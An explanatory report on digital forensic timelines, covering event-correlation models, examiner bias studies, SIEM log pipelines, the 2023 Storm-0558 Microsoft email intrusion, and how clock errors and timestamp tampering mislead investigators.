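Hargreaves and Patterson also kept links from each high-level event back to the low-level events behind it, and from those to the raw data on the disk. Without these links, an investigator would have to trust the connection the program made without being able to check it. Even with them, "USB device connected" doesn't mean that anyone copied files. For that, the investigator would need something like Carvey's shortcuts to the stick's drive letter.

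High-level events also make it easier to compare computers. If two disks both produce a connection event with the serial number 4C53, the same USB stick was probably plugged into both machines, and an investigator can see this without comparing two lists of several million rows.

The main weakness is that somebody has to write each rule and revise it when Windows changes where it keeps the records. A timeline of high-level events therefore contains the activities that the rule writers expected. An intruder who does something new will appear only in the low-level rows, if at all. Another problem, which Debinski and colleagues point out, is that the 2012 program used its own parsers, so people who already had a log2timeline file couldn't apply the rules to it. Other researchers proposed a similar method for log2timeline data in 2020.

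### Defining what links two events

Yoan Chabot and colleagues objected that high-level events make a timeline easier to read but don't provide an analysis of what caused what. Their paper, *A complete formalized knowledge representation model for advanced digital forensics timeline analysis*, addresses this by defining the parts of an incident precisely enough for a program to reason about them.

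In their model, an event has a start time, an end time and a location, together with three sets:

- the subjects involved, which can be people or programs;
- the objects affected, such as files or web pages;
- the other events to which it is linked.

The model also defines the possible links. A subject can take part in an event or be affected by it. An event can create, remove, modify or use an object. One event can form part of another or cause it, and a cause can't start after its effect. A footprint, the model's term for an artefact, supports an event, subject or object if the investigator used the footprint to deduce something about it. A program can therefore list all the footprints behind any part of the account, much as a Timesketch story links a sentence to its rows.

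To suggest which events belong together, the model adds four scores:

correlation = time + subjects + objects + expert rules

If one event ends before the other starts, the time score is 1 divided by the gap between them, so closer events score higher. The subject score is the number of subjects the two events share, divided by the number of subjects in the event that has more. The object score works the same way. Each expert rule the pair satisfies adds another 1, so a few rules can outweigh the other scores.

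The worked example is an invented case about an employee who may have used the company's connection for illegal downloads. Someone visits the front page of warez.com at 10:35:43 and bookmarks it ten seconds later. Both events involve the same page and, according to the model, the same user. With equal weights and time in seconds, the pair scores 0.1 for time, 1 for the subject and 1 for the object, or 2.1 in total. The first visit scores less than 0.001 when paired with an event about twenty minutes later that shares neither user nor page.

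Chabot and colleagues conclude that the visit was voluntary, since the bookmark suggests the user wanted to return. The bookmark is useful evidence because a browser can also record a visit after a redirect that nobody chose. But the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts closeness in time twice, once in the time score and again through the shared subject. The bookmark's footprint didn't identify a user, so the program assigned it to that user because it fell between the first and last page visits of the user's session. It would have made the same assignment if somebody else had briefly used the computer during that session and added the bookmark.

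The formal model lets a reader find this problem by following the links. An investigator who wrote "the user bookmarked the page" from experience might have made the same assumption without recording it. The model requires all timestamps to have been corrected beforehand. It has also been slow in practice. Debinski and colleagues report that a later tool by Chabot's group took about three hours to process 20,000 entries. At that rate, a timeline of two million entries would take more than twelve days.

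### What happens when people read the evidence

All these tools are built on the assumption that they help investigators reach better answers, but few people have tested it. Olsson and Boldt (2009) tested it with their prototype, TimeLab. Users finished sooner, were more accurate and made fewer errors with TimeLab than with the commercial program, and they found TimeLab more intuitive.

The extra accuracy matters because people can answer faster by being careless. Still, Olsson and Boldt described the test as preliminary. It supports the claim that a visual timeline helps people find events that are close together in time, but it can't show how experienced examiners would cope with ten million rows.

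In *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, Sunde and Dror (2021) gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same evidence file but varied the background story. Some examiners received only basic information about the case. Others also heard that the suspect had confessed, that she had a motive, or that the police thought somebody had framed her. They then compared how many of eleven traces in the file each examiner reported.

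No examiner found all eleven traces, and most found between five and eight, according to Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias*. Examiners whose background story suggested that the suspect might be innocent reported the fewest traces, and those whose story included a motive reported the most. Hearing about the confession didn't have the largest effect, possibly because an examiner who believes the case is solved has less reason to keep looking.

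Examiners also disagreed with one another. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports low consistency, and the measure of agreement was below 0.667. On the usual scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

The finding about disagreement is probably the stronger of the two. The examiners were split among four background stories, which left only about 13 in each group, so a few unusually thorough people could have shifted a group's average. The study also used one invented case, so it doesn't give an error rate for real investigations. But its results make it hard to treat one examiner's timeline as definitive. If an examiner misses a trace, a reader won't be able to tell from the account that anything is missing.

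Time spent seems to explain some of the variation. Freiling and Zoubek (2017), in *Do digital investigators have to program*, split 39 graduate students into ten groups and gave each group eleven weeks to work on one of three cases. The students logged what they did and how long it took. Groups that put in more total effort generally got better results, which is a reason to be careful with tools sold mainly on speed.

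### Checking the reader

Sunde and Dror see "a serious and urgent need for quality assurance", as The Justice Gap quotes them. They recommend giving examiners only the background they need for the task. An examiner searching Jean's laptop needs to know about the spreadsheet and the relevant dates, but not whether her colleagues think she did it. They also want laboratories to test examiners with fake cases that look like real ones.

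This advice seems relevant to agent runs, although Sunde and Dror didn't study them. If a reviewer starts with the agent's final message, a claim there that the run succeeded, or that the agent broke every rule, can influence how they read the rest of the record. Reading the tool calls and their effects first would at least delay that influence.

Another common recommendation is to write down competing hypotheses before searching, along with the traces that each would leave. For Jean's spreadsheet, the list might look like this:

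| Hypothesis | What should be on the disk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Jean knowingly sent it to an outsider | A sent message with the file, to an address she had reason to recognise | An earlier request that appears to come from her company's president |
| Somebody tricked Jean into sending it | A request from a false sender, followed by her reply with the file | No request before she sent the file |
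| An intruder took it without her help | Signs of remote access or malicious software at the relevant time | The file attached to a message in Jean's own sent mail |

Each row is a reason for the investigator to look for evidence against a favourite theory. No single trace is conclusive, because Jean could have deleted a message and an intruder could have used her mail program. The method works better if the investigator also considers how easily someone could have altered each trace.

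The C-Scale is a scale for expressing the strength of evidence. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (2024) explains that evidence is stronger on this scale when independent sources agree, especially if they are hard to tamper with. By this measure, a matching record on the company's firewall would support a laptop's setup log more strongly than a registry key from the same laptop would. Examiners have to judge tamper resistance themselves, however, and the paper notes that earlier research had not evaluated it for the sources used in timelines.

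A second examiner should catch some of the traces the first one misses. If each finds seven of eleven traces and their misses are independent, together they would find between nine and ten on average. In practice the gain would be smaller because some traces are hard for everyone to find, and smaller still if the second examiner saw the first one's conclusions before starting. Many second reads probably work this way, because a full independent examination doubles the work.

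If the first examiner records the searches, filters and parser settings, a second can repeat them and check what they excluded. NIST states that formalising forensic reasoning and processes leads to more reliable and repeatable results. This is plausible, but two examiners can run the same documented search and both miss what it left out.

There is little evidence that such measures improve results. In 2022 NIST published a black-box study, which scored examiners' answers without looking at how they reached them. Volunteers worked on a mock phone case, a mock hard-drive case or both. NIST compared their scores with their education, experience and workplace, including whether their laboratory was accredited and whether they had taken proficiency tests. According to Forensic Resources' *Results from a black box study for digital forensic examiners*, only completing a certification programme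 correlated with better scores. The programmes may have taught useful skills, or better examiners may have been more likely to complete one. Because people chose whether to take part, the study can't show which explanation is right.

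## Investigation views in security monitoring systems

An examiner who copies a disk gets whatever the machine still holds by the time somebody has noticed a problem. A company with thousands of machines can't work that way every day, and an intruder may already have wiped the disk that matters. Security teams therefore have each machine send copies of its log entries to a central system as it writes them. That system is the SIEM, short for security information and event management. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines it as software that collects, centralises and analyses logs for cyber security. (SOAR platforms automate parts of the response.)

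The central copies survive the loss of the machine. If somebody wipes Dana's laptop at noon, the security team still has the 10:05:21 entry that records the start of rates.exe, provided the laptop had sent it. An intruder who deletes the logs on the laptop would also have to break into the central store to remove the copies.

The drawback of a SIEM is that it contains only the kinds of record that somebody chose in advance to collect, from machines that somebody connected, whereas a disk also keeps many by-products that nobody asked for. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that connects ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, which manage Windows accounts. The team can't see events on the other two, even in a later search. The Directorate also warns that a failed query often returns an empty report, which is easy to mistake for a sign that nothing happened.

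### One record from the laptop to a case

The entry about rates.exe shows how the system works. The details below are invented, but the steps are typical.

A small program on the laptop, called a forwarder, picks entries from the Windows event log and sends them on. Windows numbers its event types, and 4688 means that a process started. The company's firewall sends its own entry, which records that the address 10.0.0.21 contacted a server at 10:05:50.

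Both entries should go first to a plain repository, and the SIEM should copy them from there. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this order because processing can damage a log, and an organisation that sends everything through the SIEM first may be left with only the processed version. It also advises teams to cut costs by extracting only the fields they need, since vendors mostly charge by data volume. If a team saved money by dropping the command line from event 4688, the instructions given to the program when it started would be missing from the SIEM, but an investigator could still find them in the original log in the repository.

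The next step is normalisation, which converts records to a common schema, an agreed list of field names and meanings. One product may call the sender's address "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", so a search for either name would miss the other product's records. In the Elastic Common Schema, from the software company Elastic, the address goes into source.ip, the account into user.name and the machine into host.name. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework is an alternative that several vendors support. Normalisation with either schema doesn't add the account and machine name missing from the firewall's entry.

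Enrichment fills some of these gaps with data from other sources. The SIEM can look up 10.0.0.21 in the network's address assignment records and add "dana-laptop" as the host name. The lookup has to use the assignment at 10:05, because another laptop may have the same address by the afternoon. The SIEM can also check the server's address against a list of known malicious addresses, which security companies sell as threat intelligence.

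A correlation rule then looks for records that are suspicious in combination. An illustrative rule might read:

*Raise an alert if a machine starts a program from a user's Downloads folder and then, within 60 seconds, contacts an address on the threat list. Both records must have the same host.name.*

The time window is 60 seconds and the join field, the value that ties the records together, is host.name. On Dana's laptop the gap was 29 seconds, so the rule would produce an alert. It would miss a program that waited five minutes before contacting the server. A one-hour window would catch that program, but it would also match more pairs of unrelated records. On a server that forty people share, matching on host.name could pair one person's download with another's connection. If the firewall's clock were a minute slow, the connection would seem to come before the program started, and the rule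 would not match them.

These rules work much like those of Hargreaves and Patterson, but they run while events are still arriving, so someone may be able to stop the intruder. Other rules compare activity with a baseline, a description of what is normal for a network. The Australian Signals Directorate expects a baseline to take at least several weeks to build. It warns that if an intruder is already in the network, the team may record the intruder's activity as normal.

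An analyst then decides whether the alert deserves a case. Analysts who see too many false alarms miss real ones or respond to them late. In Microsoft Sentinel, a widely used SIEM, case files are called incidents. Each incident contains alerts, evidence, comments and a log of the actions that people or automated processes have taken on it. A second analyst can use the log to see how the first one handled the case.

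### Three kinds of timeline

An incident page in Microsoft Sentinel shows a timeline of alerts and bookmarks, which are evidence that somebody saved while searching. Microsoft describes the timeline as being in the order things happened, but the time beside each item is when the system created the alert or the analyst created the bookmark. Many SIEM queries run at intervals, so a rule that runs on the hour could create an alert at 11:00 for events at 10:05, and a bookmark from Thursday could describe something that happened on Monday. To find the real sequence, an analyst has to open each item and read the underlying log entries, which Sentinel allows from the same page.

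Sentinel also offers a timeline for a single entity, such as a user account, a machine, a network address or a file. It lists alerts involving the entity and related activities that Sentinel found in logs. According to Microsoft's description of entity pages, the timeline inside an incident covers only the period of the incident's alerts. The full entity page goes back further, so it is better for finding evidence that a password was stolen three weeks earlier.

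In August, Microsoft (2026) announced a broader version for Defender, its suite of security products, with a roll-out planned from mid-September to mid-October. It combines activity and alerts for an identity and its linked accounts in one chronological list. This should help when an intruder moves from someone's everyday account to their administrator account, because a timeline of the first account would stop there. But the list draws on Microsoft's own security products, so it presumably omits activity recorded by another vendor's firewall.

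Elastic's *Timeline* describes a tool that starts almost empty. Analysts drag in fields to build a query. Results must match all filters placed side by side, but need to match at least one of those stacked vertically. The results include both alerts and raw events unless the analyst hides the raw events. Analysts can pin rows, attach notes and add the finished timeline to a case, much as in Timesketch. They can also search for an ordered sequence of events, and Elastic groups the matching rows by colour. Analysts can turn a useful sequence into a detection rule.

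The choice of timeline changes what an investigator of Dana's laptop would see:

| Timeline | What it includes | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in one incident | Matches to a rule, and evidence somebody saved | The download and the opening of the archive, which matched no rule |
| One entity, the account "dana" | Records that name the account | The connection to the server, because the firewall recorded only an address |
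| Assembled by an analyst | Rows that the analyst's query selected | Another laptop that contacted the same server, if the query named only Dana's |

A timeline the analyst assembles can be the most complete, because it can draw on everything in the SIEM, but it also depends most on what the analyst already suspects. An alert timeline includes the events that matched the alert rules, even those that contradict the analyst's theory.

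### The stolen government email of 2023

Most victims of a theft that began in May 2023 never had the relevant log, so none of these views would have helped them. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together US officials and private experts to study major incidents.

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, got into the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. One victim was the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The group had somehow obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens, which show a mail system that a user has signed in. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it work on government and company accounts too.

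This left little to find on the victims' own devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre initially suspected that someone was stealing tokens from phones and similar devices, and spent two days gathering as many as it could, but this line of inquiry produced nothing useful.

The evidence was in MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only with a premium service. The State Department had bought the licence that included it, but few if any of the other victims had. State's security team had used the log to list every application that accessed its mailboxes and to compare each one's activity with its usual behaviour. The team named one of the resulting rules "Big Yellow Taxi".

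On 16 June 2023, the day after State first noticed anomalies, that rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. State rated the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day. By 19 June it had determined that an intruder had accessed six of its accounts.

The licence alone would not have been enough. State also had three years of experience with unusual access to mailboxes, and an analyst who didn't dismiss another moderate alert. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied the very large MailItemsAccessed log, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. But the log was still necessary, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in it, after imitating the attack as closely as it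 could without the stolen key.

The Commerce Department was one of the victims that did not have the log. Microsoft notified it on 23 June and initially reported that the intruders had taken data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft later provided showed that the first access was on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium logging, but this recorded only later events, so Commerce could not check the earlier period for itself. The British investigators had the same difficulty with the victims in their cases.

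According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had never collected the missing data for Commerce, because the department lacked the licence. However, CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) says that Microsoft identified the victims from MailItemsAccessed events with unexpected application identifiers. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but part of the explanation may be that Microsoft's own teams had logging that customers didn't. Microsoft told Commerce that some of its information came from that logging.

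Microsoft's logs also had gaps. The company dated the start of the intrusion to 15 May, but the Board heard that it might have started earlier, because Microsoft's standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine how or when the group had stolen the key. Its staff drew up 46 hypotheses and were still investigating them nine months after the discovery.

Disk forensics still helped. US investigators obtained a disk image of a server the intruders had rented, and State used it to find one more compromised account that it had missed.

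Microsoft later extended the premium logs to customers with E3 and G3 licences and above, and raised the default retention for standard customers from 90 to 180 days. It completed the roll-out in June 2024, according to CISA. Somebody still has to switch on two of the logs in the playbook.

### Which logs to collect, and for how long

*Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, a companion to the Australian guidance that also appears in CISA's *Guidance for SIEM and SOAR Implementation*, suggests a loose order of priority for logs from a typical company network. Endpoint detection and response programs, which run on each machine and report what happens there, come first. Their recommended records include prefetch files, shortcuts, recent commands and typed web addresses, which would be familiar to a disk examiner. Network devices come second, followed by the Windows servers that manage accounts,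 ordinary Windows machines, and finally Linux and Apple computers. An organisation that runs AI agents on Linux servers would probably want to rank Linux logs higher.

For firewalls, the list covers outgoing connections whether the firewall allowed or blocked them, but marks allowed incoming connections as optional. The entry about Dana's laptop recorded an outgoing connection, so a company that followed the list would have it.

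The document discourages "logging for the sake of logging" and strongly advises against using a SIEM to store everything. This is sensible because too much data is expensive and makes it harder to write good rules. But a team can't always tell beforehand which log it will need. In 2022, MailItemsAccessed was a very large log that few organisations analysed, and a team trying to save money could easily have dropped it. As a reasonable compromise, a team can keep logs that don't seem to belong in the SIEM in a cheaper repository, as long as investigators can search it.

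Official advice on retention varies with the kind of record:

| Source | Records | Suggested minimum or starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate | Administrative and security-related events | One year |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Informational logs that give context | 90 days |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Access to customers' business data in the cloud | Six months, at no extra charge |
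| Cyber Safety Review Board | Access to signing keys and the systems that hold them | The key's whole active life and two years after it expires |

The Australian figures are for organisations new to detection. Under the guidance, the right retention period depends on how long an organisation usually takes to notice a threat and on its legal duties. Keeping contextual records for a shorter period is risky because a company that discovers an intrusion after four months may still have the entry for a suspicious sign-in but have lost the records that would explain it.

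The Board's advice on signing keys is much stricter. In the case it reviewed, the stolen key dated from 2016 and still worked in 2023, so following the advice would have preserved seven years of access records. Microsoft believes the theft was probably connected to a break-in in 2021, two years before anybody noticed that email had been stolen, and by then a one-year limit would have deleted the access records from 2021.

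Retaining logs doesn't help if a machine has stopped sending them. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to have a process for spotting this, which may be the cheapest measure in the document.

### When an agent uses somebody's account

AI agents often act under an account that belongs to a person or a service. If Dana lets an agent answer her routine mail and it signs in as her, the entity timeline for "dana" will contain both her actions and the agent's, all under the same name. A reviewer who sees 300 messages opened in a minute could guess from the speed that the agent opened them, but couldn't tell from the timeline whether Dana or the agent opened a single contract and forwarded it.

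An analyst would need a field other than the account to separate the agent's actions from Dana's. The application identifiers that exposed Storm-0558 are one candidate. If the agent reads mail through its own application, the analyst can filter by that application's identifier. If the agent controls the browser on Dana's laptop, the mail system will probably record the same application for both, and the analyst will need the harness's transcript to tell which actions were the agent's.

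The problem can be worse with service accounts, which are meant for programs rather than people. A company might run twenty agents under one account called "cloud-cleanup". If one of them deletes a database, the entity timeline shows that the account did it but mixes the actions of all twenty. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended, for other reasons, that cloud providers link all tokens that come from the same sign-in and show customers the link in their logs. If each agent signed in separately, this link would let an analyst pick out one agent's actions.

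An agent's activity may also make baselines less useful for spotting intruders. If Dana's agent reads hundreds of messages every night for a month, heavy reading at night becomes normal for her account. An intruder with her password could then do the same without standing out.

Giving each agent its own account would remove much of the confusion, but Dana's timeline would no longer show what the agent did at her request. The analyst would have to connect the two accounts. Defender's new view might do this if the company had linked the accounts and each row still showed which one acted.

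## When timestamps and records mislead

Investigators sort events by their timestamps, so a wrong timestamp puts an event in the wrong place, and the error may not be visible in the finished timeline. Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had shot his wife at around 9:05 a.m. on 23 December 2015, but her fitness tracker had recorded spells of activity until 10:05. The defence argued that such a tracker takes its time from the device it synchronises with, whose clock could have been wrong. A prosecution expert thought an error of an hour very unlikely, and Dabate was convicted in May 2022.

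In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) rely on press reports of the case and consider the defence's argument not entirely unreasonable. The tracker's data would fit Dabate's story only if its clock had been about an hour fast. His wife's iPhone also recorded Facebook activity at about 9:40, but if the tracker took its time from that phone, both records depended on the same clock.

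### Ways a time can be wrong

An accurate timestamp may not mean what the reader assumes, as with the 1999 print date on the Windows XP add-on. In *Understanding Timestamps in Digital Forensics*, Thompson treats a mismatch between an image's internal creation date and the one in the file system as a clue that somebody copied the file from elsewhere. In the lecture slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey (2025) discusses a murder case in which a forensic report used an iPhone's list of frequent locations to place the defendant's phone at the scene at the time of the killing. The entry and exit times in that list are about three minutes to an hour later than the real ones. Somebody who treats them as exact could conclude that a phone was still at a scene after its owner had left.

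Time zones can cause errors of several hours. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, describes a break-in that a web server logged at 04:42:31 on 8 March. That kind of log usually uses Greenwich time, but an administrator can switch it to local time. On a server in New York, the entry could mean a local time of 23:42 on 7 March or 04:42 on 8 March. If an investigator asks an internet provider who was using an IP address at the wrong hour, the provider may name an innocent person.

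Resolution is the smallest difference in time that a record can express. If a log rounds to the second and has hundreds of entries for the same second, the timestamps don't show their order. Network statistics are sometimes available only as ten-minute totals, in which a website that somebody used for ten minutes can look the same as one they opened for a few seconds.

Software may also write a record some time after the event. In one of Casey's examples, 17 seconds passed between a network event and its entry in the intrusion detection system's log. Many log servers timestamp entries when they arrive, using their own clocks. If the server's clock is wrong, the entries will have the wrong times even if the computers that sent them had accurate clocks.

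The clock itself can be wrong. Its offset is how far it differs from the reference time, and its drift is the gradual change in that offset because the clock runs slightly too fast or too slow. Casey measured the offsets of 355 computers on a university network and found four that were more than six years slow. *Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Most computers now synchronise their clocks automatically, so these old figures probably overstate the problem today. However, Vanini and colleagues cite 2017 research that found wrong clocks were a major cause of security certificate errors in Chrome.

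### Correcting for a wrong clock

If the investigator knows the offset, the correction is simple:

reference time = recorded time + offset

A reviewer corrects a timestamp by adding the clock's offset, which is positive for a slow clock and negative for a fast one. An entry stamped 14:00:00 by a clock that was 90 seconds slow belongs at 14:01:30.

With drift, the investigator needs the offset at the time of the event, which may differ from the offset on the day they seized the machine. Suppose a server was two minutes slow at noon on Monday and four minutes slow at noon on Friday. If it drifted steadily, it lost 30 seconds a day:

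offset = 2 minutes + 30 seconds × days since Monday noon

If a clock was two minutes slow at noon on Monday and four minutes slow at noon on Friday, and it drifted steadily, an entry stamped noon on Wednesday needs three minutes added. An investigator who had measured the clock only on Friday would have added four. If somebody reset the clock on Tuesday, assuming steady drift between the two measurements would give the wrong correction for Wednesday, so an investigator has to find out whether the clock jumped as well as how fast it drifted.

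### When the order stays unknown

Often investigators can only put limits on the clock error. The login server and file server from the start of this report show why this matters. The file server recorded a download at 02:11, and the login server recorded jsmith's sign-in at 02:14. Suppose each clock could be wrong by up to two minutes in either direction, including rounding:

- The download happened between 02:09 and 02:13.
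- The sign-in happened between 02:12 and 02:16.

The intervals overlap from 02:12 to 02:13, so jsmith could have signed in at 02:12:10 and downloaded the files at 02:12:50, or the download could have come first. Sorting the two rows by timestamp puts the download first, but the evidence doesn't support that order.

Heinzl and Nissl give the general rule that, when an investigator knows only the limits of each clock's error, the order of two events is certain only if their timestamps differ by more than the sum of the two possible errors. Here the timestamps differ by three minutes and the possible errors add up to four, so the order is uncertain. If the administrators could show that the file server's clock was never more than 30 seconds out, the sum would fall to two and a half minutes. That would establish that the download came first, so the 02:14 sign-in could not explain it.

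Investigators can sometimes establish the order of events without a clock. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) uses sequence numbers in databases and the positions of lines in log files. Each such source gets its own timeline, so an event can be placed in order even if its timestamp is missing or wrong. An agent's transcript can help in the same way if it lists tool calls in sequence. However, line numbers show the order in which a program wrote the lines, which may differ from the order of events if writing was delayed.

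Messages can link the timelines of two machines, because a message is always sent before it is received. If both records of a message are trustworthy, everything the sender's machine did before sending it happened before everything the recipient's machine did after receiving it. This holds however far apart the two machines' clocks are.

### Checking a clock against outside records

Early research on checking clocks used web pages. In 2002 Weil compared the times that web servers had put into pages with the times at which a computer had saved them. Schatz, Mohay and Clark extended this in 2006 with an automated method that matched a computer's browser records to the logs of its internet provider's proxy server, through which web requests pass. The same request appears in both places, so the difference between its two times estimates the offset, and many such pairs over several weeks can reveal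 drift. The provider holds the proxy logs, so an investigator may need a court's permission to get them, and the provider may already have deleted them.

Vanini and colleagues looked on the computer itself for time anchors, which they define as artefacts associated with both a time from the computer's clock and a time from a reliable outside source. To test the idea, they made two copies of a Windows 10 virtual machine, set the clock on one back by about three hours, and carried out the same actions on both, including a Google search.

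On the machine with the slow clock, an investigator could check the time of that search as follows:

1. Find the record of the search. Chrome's history gives its time as 13:10:52 on the computer's clock.
2. Look for an outside time in the same record. Google had put one in the web address, 16:05:55.
3. Subtract the recorded time from the outside time, after converting both to one time zone. The offset is 2 hours, 55 minutes and 3 seconds.
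4. Repeat this with other anchors close in time. A visit to Outlook nine minutes later gives 2:55:12, and the cached copies of pages from the search also give about 2:55.
5. Exclude anchors with an outdated outside time. When someone reopens a tab, the address may still contain the time of the original search. On the machine with the correct clock, a tab reopened at 11:34 contained a time from 10:44, which could make that clock look 49 minutes fast.
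6. Add the offset to the recorded time. The search took place at about 16:05, which matches the researchers' own notes.

The method works well here because the search created its own anchors. Opening or creating a file usually doesn't create one, so the investigator has to rely on anchors before and after it. These can mislead even when they are close to the file's timestamp. Suppose a clock is right all morning and there are anchors at 10:00 and 10:04. At 15:02, somebody opens a file while the clock is five hours slow. The file's access time is recorded as 10:02, between two anchors that correctly show that the clock was right.

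Vanini and colleagues therefore also search for time anomalies, signs on the machine that its clock didn't advance normally. Windows can log a clock change with the old and new times. Record numbers can also conflict with timestamps. In a second experiment, Chrome recorded visit 117 at 16:55:34 and visit 118 at 13:21:29. An unusual gap between automatic synchronisations may be another sign.

The researchers did this work by hand because Plaso didn't extract all the outside times they needed, such as those that mail servers put in message headers. A super-timeline can therefore omit the times that would show that a computer's clock was wrong. The outside source can also be wrong, though in their experiments the busiest web servers all gave the correct time.

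### What detection systems assume about time

Heinzl and Nissl asked whether intrusion detection software deals with these problems. They surveyed programs that recognise attacks by tracking what happens on a machine, such as which files a process reads and which addresses it contacts. They also included older programs that combine alerts, and methods for investigating an attack afterwards. They selected 175 papers and checked 160 in full.

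None of the sampled systems came with a figure for the clock error that remains after synchronisation. Of the 52 papers whose detectors used records from individual machines, four described a condition or convention for the order in which records arrive, and none specified when its conclusions would still hold if records were late or missing. Of 38 papers on newer detectors, 28 assumed the records were trustworthy or put tampering outside their scope. Some of the work on alert programs from 2000 to 2006 was more careful and at least discussed the gap between clocks.

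For example, an intruder reads a stored password on machine A, somebody signs in to machine B from A's address, and data leaves B. To conclude that the intruder stole and used the password, a program has to assume that the intruder read it before the sign-in. If the program relies on timestamps from two clocks, they must differ by more than the possible offset between the clocks. The program also has to assume that it was the same password and that the data came from A, since neither fact is in the records.

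These results don't show that detectors often get the order of events wrong. In one industrial test the survey describes, the attack steps were 45 to 75 minutes apart, so a few seconds of clock error would hardly matter. Clock error matters more when steps follow each other within a second, as they can when an AI agent issues the commands. The survey includes no experiments, and Heinzl and Nissl coded the papers once, with help from AI systems and without an independent second coder. They disclose that they founded a company that develops software for reasoning about time, but they don't evaluate that software in the paper.

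They propose that anyone who makes a claim based on time should answer six questions:

1. Does each timestamp give the time of the event or the time somebody observed it?
2. What establishes the order: timestamps, sequence numbers or cause and effect?
3. How wrong could the clocks be, and how precise are the timestamps?
4. What happens if records arrive late, out of order or not at all?
5. How does the system identify the same process or account over time and across machines?
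6. Which records could the attacker change?

They also suggest that a detector should output the reasoning behind each conclusion, the records and rules it used, and its assumptions. Hargreaves and Patterson's program already kept links to its evidence, so the main addition is the list of assumptions. To test such a system, researchers would take recordings of known attacks, delete, delay or reorder records, and shift clocks by known amounts. They would then count how often the system was right, how often it was wrong, and how often it wrongly reported that the records were inconclusive. This seems a better test than accuracy on complete records, because a system that always gives a firm answer would do badly when the evidence was poor.

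### When somebody may have changed the records

The traditional defence against altered records relies on one act leaving traces in several places. Guðjónsson also used this point to argue for super-timelines. *Analysis of Evidence Using Formal Event Reconstruction* (2013) describes a version that Stallard and Levitt proposed in 2003. They look for data that should agree because the system stores the same information more than once, and they use any disagreement to form a theory of the attack. On Dana's laptop, the event log and the prefetch file both give 10:05:21 as the time when rates.exe ran. If the prefetch file gave a date in the previous month, the investigator would look for the cause. The method is weaker on an ordinary home computer with few logs, because an attacker may be able to forge or remove all the traces that should agree.

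Timestamps can also disagree for innocent reasons. A file unpacked from an archive can keep the modification time recorded there, so a program that arrived today may seem to be two years old. In slides, Casey criticises a statement that a user had definitely backdated a system on 18 November 2018. There was no trace of a deliberate act by the user, and Windows can sometimes save new content with an old file's metadata, a feature called file tunnelling. Timestamps that agree don't prove a record is genuine either, since somebody could have forged them to be consistent.

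Vanini, Gruber and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction*, explain why timestamps are easy to change. They are not essential, and users can tamper with them in several ways even while the system is running. Heinzl and Nissl distinguish four capabilities an attacker may have, which suggest where an investigator should look for better evidence:

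| What the attacker could change | Where better evidence might be |
|---|---|
| Times stored with files | Separate log entries, made when somebody changed the files |
| Individual log entries | Copies already sent to another machine, or logs designed to reveal later changes |
| Everything on one machine | A firewall, mail server or other system outside the attacker's control |
| Every source of records | Something other than digital records |

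A tamper-evident log can reveal changes only to entries that reached it. The system may still lose an entry after the event happens but before committing it to the log. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* proposes a scoring system for sources.

A timestamp that appears to come from an independent device may depend on a computer the suspect controls. In a 1995 murder case that Casey describes, the main suspect, who was later convicted, said he had been at work. His alibi relied heavily on when somebody had last configured a network device there. The device had no clock and took the time from a Macintosh that the suspect controlled, which also held the only log of the configuration. Investigators hadn't collected the Macintosh in their initial search, so nobody could determine whether the time was genuine.

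### Stating how strong the evidence is

The C-Scale goes back to a table that Casey published in 2002. He had considered calculating the uncertainty of a web server's log entry, but its time zone, clock, origin and integrity were all in doubt and he saw no clear way to combine them. The scale is a rougher substitute. His 2025 version has these levels, here in simplified wording:

| Level | State of the evidence |
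|---|---|
| C0 | It contradicts known facts |
| C1 | It is highly questionable |
| C2 | There is only one source, and it isn't difficult to tamper with |
| C3 | Tampering is more difficult, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or there are unexplained inconsistencies |
| C4 | Tampering is much more difficult, and several independent sources agree |
| C5 | Tampering is very much more difficult and independent sources agree, but small uncertainties remain, such as time errors or lost data |
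| C6 | The evidence is tamper-proof, or would reveal tampering, and is unquestionable |

In the 2025 version, the examiner gives the evidence a level for each competing hypothesis. For the Google search on the slow machine, Vanini and colleagues suggest C5.5 for the hypothesis that the clock was about 2 hours and 55 minutes slow, and C0.5 for the hypothesis that it was correct. For a file on a machine whose clock was correct, they suggest C3 for both a correct clock and a wrong one, because the nearest anchors were more than an hour away on either side and don't settle the question.

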